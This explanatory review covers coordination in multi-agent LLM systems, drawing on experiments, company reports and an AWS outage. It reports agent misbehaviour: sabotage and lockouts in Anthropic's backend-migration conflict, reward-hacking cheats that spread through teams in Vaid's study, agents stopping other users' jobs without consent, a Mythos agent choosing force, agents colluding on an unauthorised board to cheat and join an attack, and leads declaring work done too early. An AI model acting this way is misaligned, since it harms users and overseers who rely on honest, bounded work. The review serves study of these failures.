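Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared central and leaderless teams on a wider range of work. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. This gave 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement, though a few combinations were missing. In a central team, a lead agent divided the task among three others and checked their work. In a leaderless team, three agents debated in rounds until they agreed. A single agent got the same total token budget as a whole team. The table shows average success on five of the benchmarks.

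| Work | One agent | Central team | Leaderless team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, a central team scored 27.8% and one agent 34.4%.

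Having a leader made a difference of at most five points in any row. The kind of work mattered far more. A central team beat one agent by 28 points on financial analysis but lost to it by 29 on planning. In the financial tasks, one agent could read the news, another the company's filings and a third the reports on its operations, and the leader combined their findings. The planning tasks involved making items in Minecraft, which takes a few steps in a row. A central team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the materials and a third make the item, although the third could have done it all in about three moves.

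The fixed token budget made this worse, because the teams spent part of it on messages and had less left for the task. A company willing to pay for more tokens might lose less by using a team.

On average, teams with a central leader scored no higher than a single agent. Across all six benchmarks, the single agent averaged 45.5% and the teams 43.9%. Kim and colleagues report 46.6% and 46.3% in their summary, which match the averages over only four of those benchmarks.

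The most relevant measure of conflict is the rate of coordination failures, which include misread messages, clashes over who does what, and agents working from different versions of the facts. The rate was 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in leaderless ones, and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where agents answered to a leader and also negotiated with each other. A leader may therefore prevent some conflicts, but combining a hierarchy with negotiation between agents seems to work badly.

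Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2 times when agents worked independently and 4.4 times in central teams. These figures are estimates, drawn from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent.

The leader's ability may also matter less than expected. Kim and colleagues compared three pairs of central teams on the web research tasks. In each pair, one team had a stronger model leading weaker ones, and the other had a weaker model leading stronger ones. The team with the weaker leader scored higher in all three pairs, by 2 to 5 points. With 100 tasks, each gap on its own could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction.

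Kim and colleagues found that a team adds little once one agent can solve more than about 45% of the tasks alone. Of their findings, this one held up best under statistical checks. They also built a formula for choosing an arrangement, which picked the best one in 87% of test cases. The formula did worse on three newer models. It recommended hybrid teams for all three, but either a centralized or a leaderless team did best with each.

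### Job titles and a chief executive in a shared code base

In August 2026, Anthropic described swarms of 10 to 80 agents that changed the same files for hours, a setup that neither Dochkina nor Kim and colleagues tested. Each swarm had 12 hours to build a text-based open-world fantasy game playable in a web browser. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and the swarm shared a forum and a code repository.

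Anthropic varied how much structure the prompt gave. A plain prompt told the agents to form teams and work together. A second listed the kinds of teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take their assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit people. This is weak evidence that structure doesn't matter, because a better organised team has little chance to do visibly better when every team fails at the main job. Anthropic's charts of how well the agents combined their code average over the three prompts, so we can't tell from them whether the chief executive reduced conflicts. The list of team types was also closer to a set of role labels than to a task assignment.

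Conflicts depended heavily on the choice of model. Agents submitted their work as pull requests, which are proposals to change the main version of the code. In swarms of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and those running Opus 4.6 opened 980, but few were merged. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them.

Agents running the newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their pull requests merged, but did so by hardly working together. Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score, which averages the proportion of each file that other agents wrote, giving more weight to files in which the agent wrote a larger share. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18. If it had written half of each file, it would score 0.5. The typical agent running either model scored low because it kept to files that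 were almost entirely its own.

These agents in effect divided up the files themselves, though the prompts Anthropic describes didn't ask them to. This keeps them from overwriting each other's work but, as in CooperBench, the separate pieces may still not work together.

Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had agents that worked on the same files a fair amount and still merged most of their changes. Anthropic doesn't explain how the agents did this. The result shows that agents don't have to stay in separate files to avoid blocking each other, but this didn't make the games better.

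Symmetry also caused trouble in an early version of this experiment, in which all the agents started at the same moment. Of the 30 agents, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the repository) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

### Choosing where to search for security flaws

The same team at Anthropic also compared agents that decided for themselves where to work with agents assigned to separate code. In the first arrangement, 45 agents with identical prompts looked for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They talked on a forum and reviewed each other's finds, and a separate agent decided which finds were valid and new. In the second, each agent searched its own part of the code and had no contact with the others. The results for Mythos Preview were:

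| | Coordinating agents | Agents assigned to separate code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Counting only finds in the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable for the tokens they used. The coordinating agents appear three times as efficient overall, but about half of their finds were outside the core code, where the assigned agents weren't told to look.

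Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches, so the assigned agents found 9 that the much larger search missed. Agents that choose for themselves go where flaws seem easiest to find, which is efficient but can leave gaps. Assigning agents means that some of them also search the unpromising places. The coordinating agents also built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, though nobody assigned them these roles.

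Self-chosen roles suit searching for flaws because reading code doesn't change it. Two agents that pick the same file waste some tokens, and an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil other agents' work. In the game-building swarms, the same freedom led to hundreds of abandoned pull requests with the older models.

### When later agents copy earlier faults

Dochkina's protocol shows each agent the finished work of the agents before it. One objection is that this also spreads their mistakes. In a sequence of 16 agents, the last 15 are all exposed to any fault in the first agent's work, which they would not be if they worked independently.

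*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how strong this effect can be for one kind of fault. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was incorrect, so every correct solution failed it. He told them not to cheat, for example by writing code that recognises the incorrect test and returns the answer needed to pass it. An honest agent could accept the failure or report the test. In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier code, usually with each piece labelled as accepted or rejected.

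When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated.

Faults could also spread through a large organisation. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

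These numbers don't measure how often agents copy an ordinary bug. Cheating was the only way to pass every test, so agents benefited from copying a teammate's cheat. A bug usually offers no such benefit, and an agent that notices one has good reason to fix it. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and four fifths of the agents ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so how the models rank may depend on the task.

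There is a little evidence, from a single case, of the same problem with honest mistakes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked in sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the team gave a confident answer. A judge reading only the final text could easily miss this sort of failure.

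Vaid's results suggest that a team working in sequence should check each piece of work before the next agent sees it. Early warnings worked well. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, compared with 12 when one teammate had warned them in the team chat and 2 when two teammates had. Once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. He hasn't tested whether deleting rejected work from the record would stop agents from copying it.

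## Experiments with agents that were not told about each other

Most of the agents described so far knew they were part of a team. Agents can also end up on the same server without knowing about each other, for example when two departments each send one to change the same program. In August 2026, Anthropic reported the results of setting up such an encounter and giving the agents contradictory instructions.

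### Three agents and one backend

In each episode, three copies of one Claude model each had their own machine and could access a fourth machine, which ran the backend of a web service (the part users don't see). The copies had instructions to migrate the backend from Python, one to Rust, one to Go and one to TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model and observed each for four hours.

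The three agents began by following their instructions, but each one's ordinary work looked like an attack to the other two. With every model, the agents quickly assumed that somebody was hindering their work on purpose. They started to sabotage each other while protecting their own changes. Their methods became more aggressive, and some agents disguised what they were doing.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

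| Ending | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent shuts the others out |
| Passivity | All agents but one give up |
| Truce | All agents agree to a settlement, by standing down or in some other way |
| Unsettled | The conflict is still going on after four hours |

Most episodes with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or stayed unsettled. Those with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of Mythos 5 episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised in notes left with the code, removed their harmful programs, explained that their instructions conflicted, and asked for a human to intervene.

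The truce count records only how an episode ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent shut the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. The 98% is therefore not the share of episodes without force, and these results do not establish that models become more peaceful as they improve.

Greater capability can make these conflicts worse or help end them. A more capable agent can carry out any plan faster, including a plan to shut the others out. To end the conflict, an agent has to realise that the others are also following instructions and then accept that it may not complete its own. Anthropic thinks the older models kept escalating because they repeatedly failed to consider the others' goals. But an agent can consider those goals and still choose force. A Mythos Preview agent reasoned that shutting the others out might harm real colleagues, then weighed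 this against an endless conflict that would make the server unusable.

The experiment can't show how often such conflicts occur. Anthropic wrote the contradictory instructions itself and gave the agents full control of the server, a combination that a careful organisation would avoid. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but doesn't describe the case. The agents in each episode were also copies of one Claude model, so they may have escalated more similarly than a group of different models would.

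### What turns or an owner could have done

The experiment had no condition with assigned roles or a fixed order of action, so it shows the problem but does not test either remedy. We can still work out what each remedy would have left unsolved.

The three instructions cannot all be satisfied if only one version of the backend can serve users. If the agents take turns, with Rust first, then Go, then TypeScript, the backend ends up in TypeScript and the first two migrations are wasted. With a lock, the language would depend on which agent acquired the lock last.

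Separate copies would be enough only if each user wanted to see a version in their preferred language without replacing the running one.

Naming the Rust agent as owner of the backend would help only if someone with authority over the task withdrew the other two instructions. If the three users work for the same company, a manager might be able to do that. If they work for different companies, they may have no common superior, and either whoever runs the server would have to decide or the users would have to agree among themselves.

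Each agent in the experiment could lock out the others, so the owner would also have needed protection. Removing the other two agents' access to the server would have provided it.

Telling the agents about each other is another untested remedy. It wouldn't have made their instructions compatible, but the agents might have been slower to assume sabotage and quicker to ask for a human.

### A contest among the agents

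In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled ownership of the backend themselves by proposing and running a contest to see which language performed best. In one episode, the Rust agent expected to win and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to appear to choose measures that favored it. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, handed over the backend, and abandoned their users' instructions.

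The contest had some merit because it used a criterion that all three agents could check, and it was better for the server than four hours of sabotage. But performance may not have been the reason a user asked for Go. A company whose programmers all know Go could sensibly prefer a slower backend that they can maintain. The agents had no authority to decide that performance mattered more. Agents that stopped and asked for a human left this decision to people, but Anthropic counts both that and the contest as truces.

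*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that the rules about who may change a goal must be set outside the agents' negotiations. A coordinator with real control could have prevented the conflict by choosing one language before work began. The commentary contrasts this with Anthropic's game-building swarms, where naming one agent chief executive made little difference, it argues, because the title gave that agent no power to cancel work or manage budgets. This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test a chief executive with those powers.

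### Agents that serve different people

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, came closer to testing a remedy. Their agents also served different users, but the users' requests competed for a limited resource and left room for compromise. In one environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a list of jobs to run overnight. All the jobs drew on one budget of tokens, which was too small for all of them. The score is the value of the completed jobs as a share of the best possible result:

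| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent serves everybody | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than episodes of the same scenario without it, so a designer who looked only at the total score would favour agents that interfere.

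Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead with no jobs of its own to the Claude teams. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it could only give advice. Both kinds of lead improved the score at every team size, and leads told to rank jobs by value beat the single agent when there were four or eight users. A lead can apparently help without the power to enforce its decisions. However, the Claude agents already rarely overrode each other, and an adviser might achieve less with models that do so more often.

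A second environment tested something close to a fixed order of action. Four users each wanted a fix merged into a shared code base before a release deadline, but there wasn't enough time to test and merge all four. Teams achieved 81% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 78% with Sonnet 5, while a single agent serving all four users achieved 92% and 93%. The teams often merged less valuable fixes before more valuable ones.

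In one variant, every agent knew the release manager's order of priority, and a lead announced at the start that the last correction would be dropped. Both models then reached 97%, though with only 15 episodes each. Opus 5 did about as well without the lead once its agents knew the order. This is good evidence for stating an order, but the order depended on the release manager having already decided whose correction would miss the deadline, and nobody had made that decision for the three migration agents.

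An order of action can also apply to the steps of a single agent. In a third environment, agents placed group orders, such as a shared meal with a spending limit, and sometimes did so before reading what the others had written. Paliskara and colleagues report that blocking an order until the agent had read its messages fixed more failed orders than running the episode again. The rule does not determine which agent goes first.

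### 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs

In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up small programs that sent the system job requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests.

Each agent had a reason to ask often, since one that asked once a minute would usually find the free place taken. Once all of them ask 30 times a second, none has an advantage and the system is kept busy refusing requests. The agents' goals were compatible as long as the jobs could wait, so an order of action suits this problem much better than it suits the migration.

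For example, the system could number each job when it first arrives and start the jobs in that order. Agents would gain nothing by asking again, so each job would need one request instead of thousands. The rule would get more jobs done if refusing millions of requests had used up capacity that could have gone to jobs. If the system had capacity for only 117 jobs anyway, the others would still have to wait, although their agents would know their place in the queue. It isn't clear from Anthropic's account which was the case.

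The system itself has to enforce the queue. If it accepts whichever request arrives when a place is free, an agent that ignores the rule will get places ahead of the agents that follow it. Telling the agents to pause after a refusal is even less effective, because identical agents may all pause for the same time.

First come, first served has its own faults. It puts a trivial job ahead of an urgent one that arrives a second later, and an agent that submits a thousand jobs at once can occupy most of the queue. Taking one job from each agent in rotation would keep a single agent from crowding out the others, but putting urgent jobs first requires somebody to decide which jobs matter most, as the release manager did for the corrections.

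Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on such rules, but adds that the forum's success would depend on the agents' instructions, their motivations and how readily the model collaborates. The figures come from one run, so they show how bad the flooding can get but not how common it is.

### Finding a partner through shared notes

Agents can also help each other through a shared resource without knowing that other agents are there. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, gave four copies of one model a short arithmetic task each and a shared store for their notes. The instructions described the store as part of the agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents. Two of the agents each needed a number that only the other could work out.

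In one run, the first of these two agents had to add up the digits of 861298, which gives 34, and the second had to do the same for 659838, which gives 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's starting number. At each step, an agent could list the names of the notes in the store, read a note, write one or submit its answer. All four agents looked in the store, found it empty, and saved their own results. The two partners then looked again, each found a note under the name of the number it was missing, and both submitted 1,326.

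A second researcher from the same group at Tampere University rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol, without seeing the original system or its results. The table counts the runs in which any agent read another agent's note, and those in which both partners submitted the correct answer. The totals differ because the table excludes runs with unusable replies or technical errors.

| Model | Read another's note, original | Read another's note, replication | Both correct, original | Both correct, replication |
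|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 of 50 | no estimate | 34 of 50 | no estimate |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 of 40 | 50 of 50 | 30 of 40 | 39 of 50 |
| GPT-5 nano | 45 of 49 | 42 of 50 | 15 of 49 | 8 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 26 of 49 | 7 of 28 | 12 of 49 | 1 of 28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 of 96 | 4 of 47 | 1 of 96 | 0 of 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
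| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The replication's results were much the same, with two exceptions. GPT-5.4 mini's rate of reading others' notes was 28 points lower, and there was no usable estimate for GPT-5.4 because 49 of its 50 runs were lost to replies in the wrong format. When the second researcher wrote new instructions for the same kind of task, coordination was less common. With GPT-6 Astra, both partners were correct in only 13 of 50 runs. The new wording may not explain the whole drop, because these runs also used different model settings.

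### What the partners needed

Abrahamsson and colleagues then changed the conditions separately, again in both versions of the experiment. GPT-6 Astra gave the clearest results:

| Condition | Both correct, original | Both correct, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with an instruction to check the workspace again | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| Same instruction, but a private store for each agent | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
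| Shared store, without that instruction | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Partner's number already in the store | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

Without the instruction to check again, the agents looked in the store once, at the start, when it was still empty. Some of their partners saved a number afterwards, but no agent listed the notes again to find it.

The last condition resembles a sequence in which the partner has already done its part. It also helped Claude Sonnet 5. Both partners were correct in 48 and 50 of 50 runs, whereas they almost never succeeded when the store started empty. A dependency graph could create this sequence by holding back the multiplication until both sums are in the store. Order alone wouldn't be enough, because most Claude Sonnet 5 agents never saved their sum, so each agent would also need the explicit task of saving it.

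The agents probably weren't trying to cooperate. They saved notes in private stores about as often as in the shared one. Of the 381 partners that read another agent's note in the original study, only 21 mentioned any other party in their recorded reasoning. Most seem to have been looking up a missing value, using a name the task had given them.

Sharing a store also led to lost updates. In the run described above, the other two agents were working out the eighth term of different number sequences. Both saved their result as "eighth_term", so the second result overwrote the first. The agent whose result was overwritten read the note back, saw that it was wrong, and submitted its own correct answer. In the runs with new instructions, the GPT-5 nano agents often chose names such as "calc" and "temp". They read values written by other agents 76 times. In 61 of these cases, the reader had saved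 a note under the same name and another agent had overwritten it.

Abrahamsson and colleagues recommend separate stores where operators don't want agents to share notes, separate sets of names where they do want sharing, and a record of who wrote each note. If each agent can write only under its own names but can read everybody's notes, agents can't overwrite each other's notes and partners can still find what they need. Shared notes can replace messages in some work. Paliskara and colleagues had agents book urgent appointments at a simulated clinic with shared patient notes. For four of five models, teams without messages did as well as or better than teams with them.

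Agents that are meant to work separately can also use a shared channel against their operators' wishes. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the investigation that Greenblatt (2026) summarises. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents that readily defer to a group are more likely to collude, while agents that pursue their own tasks too eagerly may have conflicts like the one over the backend.

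## What deployed systems show

Companies have begun to publish accounts of agents that worked together for days or weeks. These reports can show that a conflict happens outside the laboratory and that a design was workable. They seldom show what caused an improvement, because developers usually change several things at once. They also can't show how common conflicts are. In a report for the Australian government, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that the public hears mainly of dramatic failures, such as a coding agent that deleted a live database. Companies tend not to disclose the subtler failures they discover.

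Reid and colleagues consulted people in industry and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents by mid-2026, although agents could still interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Programming tools were the main exception, so the most detailed accounts come from companies that sell these tools.

### Cursor's shared task file

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the company's attempts to keep hundreds of agents working on one project for weeks. In February, Cursor offered such agents to paying customers (*Expanding our long-running agents research preview*, 2026), so Lin's accounts also promote a product.

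In the first design, all agents had equal status. Each one checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it for too long or failed to release it, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. Lin's longer account from February, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting didn't help. Cursor also gave the agents a tool for waiting on another agent's work, but they rarely used it.

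Cursor first protected the agents' shared task list with a lock, which worked only if every agent handled it properly. Cursor then replaced the lock with a version check enforced by the software, which was simpler and more robust. However, the check didn't make any agent responsible for the hard parts of the project, and the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes.

### From equal agents to planners and workers

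Cursor then tried several ways of dividing responsibility:

| Design | Who owned what | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equal agents | Each agent owned the tasks it claimed | Long waits, and nobody took on hard tasks |
| Planner, executor, workers and judge | The executor had to deliver the planner's plan, and each worker had one task | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt |
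| One executor with workers | The executor planned, assigned, reviewed and merged | It was overloaded, did work itself and announced completion too early |
| Planners, subplanners and workers | Each planner owned part of the goal, and each worker had one task | Some agents still changed the same files |

In the last design, a root planner is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It hands large parts of the goal to subplanners, which can divide them again. Each worker takes one task, works in its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When it finishes, it reports its results and concerns to the planner that requested the task. That planner can then add or change tasks, which the planner in the second design could not do until the next round.

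Cursor also removed two controls that had forced agents to wait. One was an integrator, an agent that checked and merged every worker's changes. It became a bottleneck because there was only one integrator for hundreds of workers. The other was a rule that the code had to be entirely correct before every commit (a saved change to the shared code). Under this rule, a single small error stopped the whole system, and many agents tried to fix it at once and got in each other's way. Cursor decided to tolerate a small, steady number of errors, and Lin suggests a separate clean-up before release.

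With this design, agents spent about a week building a web browser of more than a million lines, peaking at around 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor didn't intend the browser for outside use. Lin wrote in January that hundreds of workers shared one branch of the code "with minimal conflicts", but he didn't say how many conflicts there were. He also wrote that the prompts mattered more than the models or the software around them, so the improvement can't be credited to the separation of planners and workers alone.

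### The old and new systems on one task

A third account, Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, comes closer to an experiment. By July, as The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports, fleets of agents had become a core part of Cursor's product, and SpaceX had bought its maker for $60 billion. Lin gave the January system and a new one the same job, which was to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Both systems had planners and workers, used the same models and had the same time limit. The clearest contrast came from the runs with the model Grok 4.5:

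| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | Paused before two hours | Four hours |
| Commits in about the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts in the whole run | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

Most of the seventyfold drop in conflicts came from the new system making far fewer commits. Lin said the old system worked at roughly 70 times the new one's pace, so the new system made about 2,000 commits if it kept up its pace for four hours. That works out to at most one conflict for every two commits, compared with about one per commit in the old system. The drop is still an improvement, since the new system passed 80% of the tests and many of the old system's commits were apparently wasted.

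The old system also had planners, but two could solve the same problem without knowing about each other. Its run produced three separate packages for SQL, the database query language. Under the new instructions, a planner must settle design decisions itself and make sure that no two parts it hands out involve the same decision. Planners record decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision refers to its document. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents.

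Popular files were another source of conflict. Many agents each added a little to them, and no agent was responsible for keeping them small. In the old run, 1,173 agents worked on the worst file. Workers can now flag a file that has grown too large, and the system locks it against further commits while an outside agent splits it into smaller ones.

Lin also changed his mind about merging. In January, he wrote that workers could handle conflicts themselves, but by July he wrote that they were bad at it and tended either to overwrite the other agent's change or to abandon their own. A neutral agent now resolves these conflicts. Unlike the old integrator, it acts only when two changes conflict, so other work doesn't wait for it. The reversal is a good reason to give little weight to a phrase like "minimal conflicts" without a number.

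The comparison can't show which change helped, because Cursor also built new version control software and added several kinds of review, and Lin doesn't report runs with any one of these changes removed. Scores also depended on the models. At the four-hour limit, they ranged from 11% to 77% under the old system and from 73% to 85% under the new one. With Fable 5 as planner, even the old system eventually passed every test, though it took 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 for the new one.

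Dividing the roles also saved money by letting a cheaper model do the work. When GPT-5.5 filled both roles, the workers alone cost $9,373. When Opus 4.8 planned and Composer 2.5 did the work, the workers cost $411 and the results were of similar quality. A company might therefore separate planners from workers even if this prevented no conflicts.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Anthropic tried a team of agents without planners in early 2026. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a C compiler in two weeks for just under $20,000. Carlini works for Anthropic, which sells the model he used, but he is frank about the compiler's faults.

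The agents had no coordinator. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file with the task's name into a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version control software Git made the second one choose another. Each agent then worked in its own copy, merged in the others' changes, submitted its own and removed the claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but according to Carlini the agents could usually resolve them.

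Claiming tasks worked well while the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests, since each agent could choose a different one. It stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, the core of an operating system. This was one large task, so the claims didn't help. All the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, and 16 agents got no further than one would have.

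Carlini solved this by changing the test so that in each trial GCC, an established compiler, handled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler handled the rest. If the result failed, the fault had to involve the files the agents' compiler had handled, and further trials could narrow it down. Different agents then found different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, so Carlini later needed another method to find those pairs.

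This is better evidence than most field reports, because the agents and the claiming method apparently stayed the same while the division of the work changed. It suggests that the success of a rule of one agent per task depends on how well the task list divides the work. However, Carlini doesn't count the overwritten changes before and after the division changed.

He used a similar idea to make testing faster. Each agent could run a random sample of 1% or 10% of the tests. An agent always got the same sample, so it could tell whether its latest change had broken something, but different agents got different samples. Together they covered far more of the tests than any one agent did, without having to discuss who should test what.

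Carlini also gave some agents permanent duties, such as removing duplicate code, speeding up the compiler or writing documentation. Each of these agents was responsible for a kind of work, but not for particular files. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests and stricter rules to keep new commits from breaking existing code. The clear division of work hadn't prevented this, since an agent can break another agent's feature without editing that feature's files.

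### Known failures in Claude Code's agent teams

Anthropic similarly warns in the Claude Code documentation that agents sometimes fail to mark a task as complete, which leaves the tasks that depend on it blocked. The software is enforcing the right order with out-of-date information, and a user may have to correct the status by hand.

The lead can also step outside its role. Sometimes it starts on the workers' tasks instead of waiting for them, or decides that the team has finished when tasks remain. Cursor's overloaded executor did the same. Anthropic suggests telling a lead that starts on the workers' tasks to wait. Users can also attach a program that runs whenever an agent tries to mark a task as complete and can block the change. A program that ran the tests could catch false claims of success, but not cases where an agent forgets to mark a finished task.

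Anthropic recommends starting with three to five agents, and using a single session for work with many dependencies or edits to the same file. Another command divides one large change among 5 to 30 agents. Anthropic says each agent has its own copy of the code and submits its own proposed change. The documentation gives no failure rates, so it shows only that these problems happen often enough for the company to warn about them.

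### How an old plan caused Amazon's outage

Ordinary automation can suffer from the same conflicts. On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power, disrupted thousands of sites and apps, including Signal and Snapchat. The outage lasted 15 hours, according to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. The programs that caused the outage were not language models, and they had carefully separated roles.

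The disruption began in DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Software finds DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a program called the Planner regularly drew up a plan of which machines should receive traffic, and other programs called Enactors put the plans into effect. Three Enactors did the same job in separate locations so that the work could continue if one failed.

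Before applying a plan, an Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in use. It then worked through a list of DynamoDB's internet names and updated each one. On the night of the outage, one Enactor was unusually slow:

| Step | Event | Plan behind DynamoDB's main regional name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The slow Enactor checks that its plan is newer than the current one, and starts | An earlier plan |
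| 2 | The Planner produces many newer plans | An earlier plan |
| 3 | A second Enactor quickly applies the newest plan everywhere | The newest plan |
| 4 | The second Enactor starts deleting very old plans, while the slow one reaches the regional name | The slow Enactor's old plan |
| 5 | The clean-up deletes that old plan | None, so the name has no addresses |

The slow Enactor's check was correct at step 1 but out of date by step 4. When the clean-up removed the plan, it also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply a new plan and engineers had to repair the system by hand. DynamoDB's addresses were fully restored after about two and a half hours, but other services were affected until the following afternoon.

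The Enactors did have locks. In a talk that Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides as a machine-made transcript, DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained that each internet name had its own lock, and that an Enactor's update failed if it no longer held that lock. But no lock covered all the names together, so the slow Enactor could take the lock for the regional name after the second one had finished with it. The two took turns properly, but the slow Enactor applied its older plan last. Howard's team had considered locks that covered several names and rejected them to keep the system simple.

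A version check built into each update would have stopped the old plan from being applied. It would also have helped if the clean-up had checked whether a plan was still in use before deleting it for being old. The name would then have kept a set of addresses, though an outdated one.

The Planner planned and the Enactors applied its plans, so better role labels would not have prevented this overwrite. A single Enactor would have prevented it, but if that Enactor had failed, all updates would have stopped. Amazon accepted the risk of conflict in return for reliability, and Howard said the arrangement had worked for years.

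### Two further failures that night

The outage led to two more coordination problems. Amazon's server management system holds a lease on each physical server, a time-limited right to manage it that must be renewed regularly. The time limit is normally a safeguard against lease holders that crash. While DynamoDB was down, many leases ran out. When it came back, the system tried to renew so many at once that attempts expired before they could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue, so the system made no progress. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and by 5:28 a.m. all the leases were back in place.

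The second problem was that new servers went into service before their network settings had reached them, so automatic health checks failed even when the servers were sound. The checks switched between failing and passing, so the system repeatedly removed working servers and put them back. Waiting for the network settings before starting the checks would have avoided this. Engineers switched off the automatic removal at 9:36 a.m.

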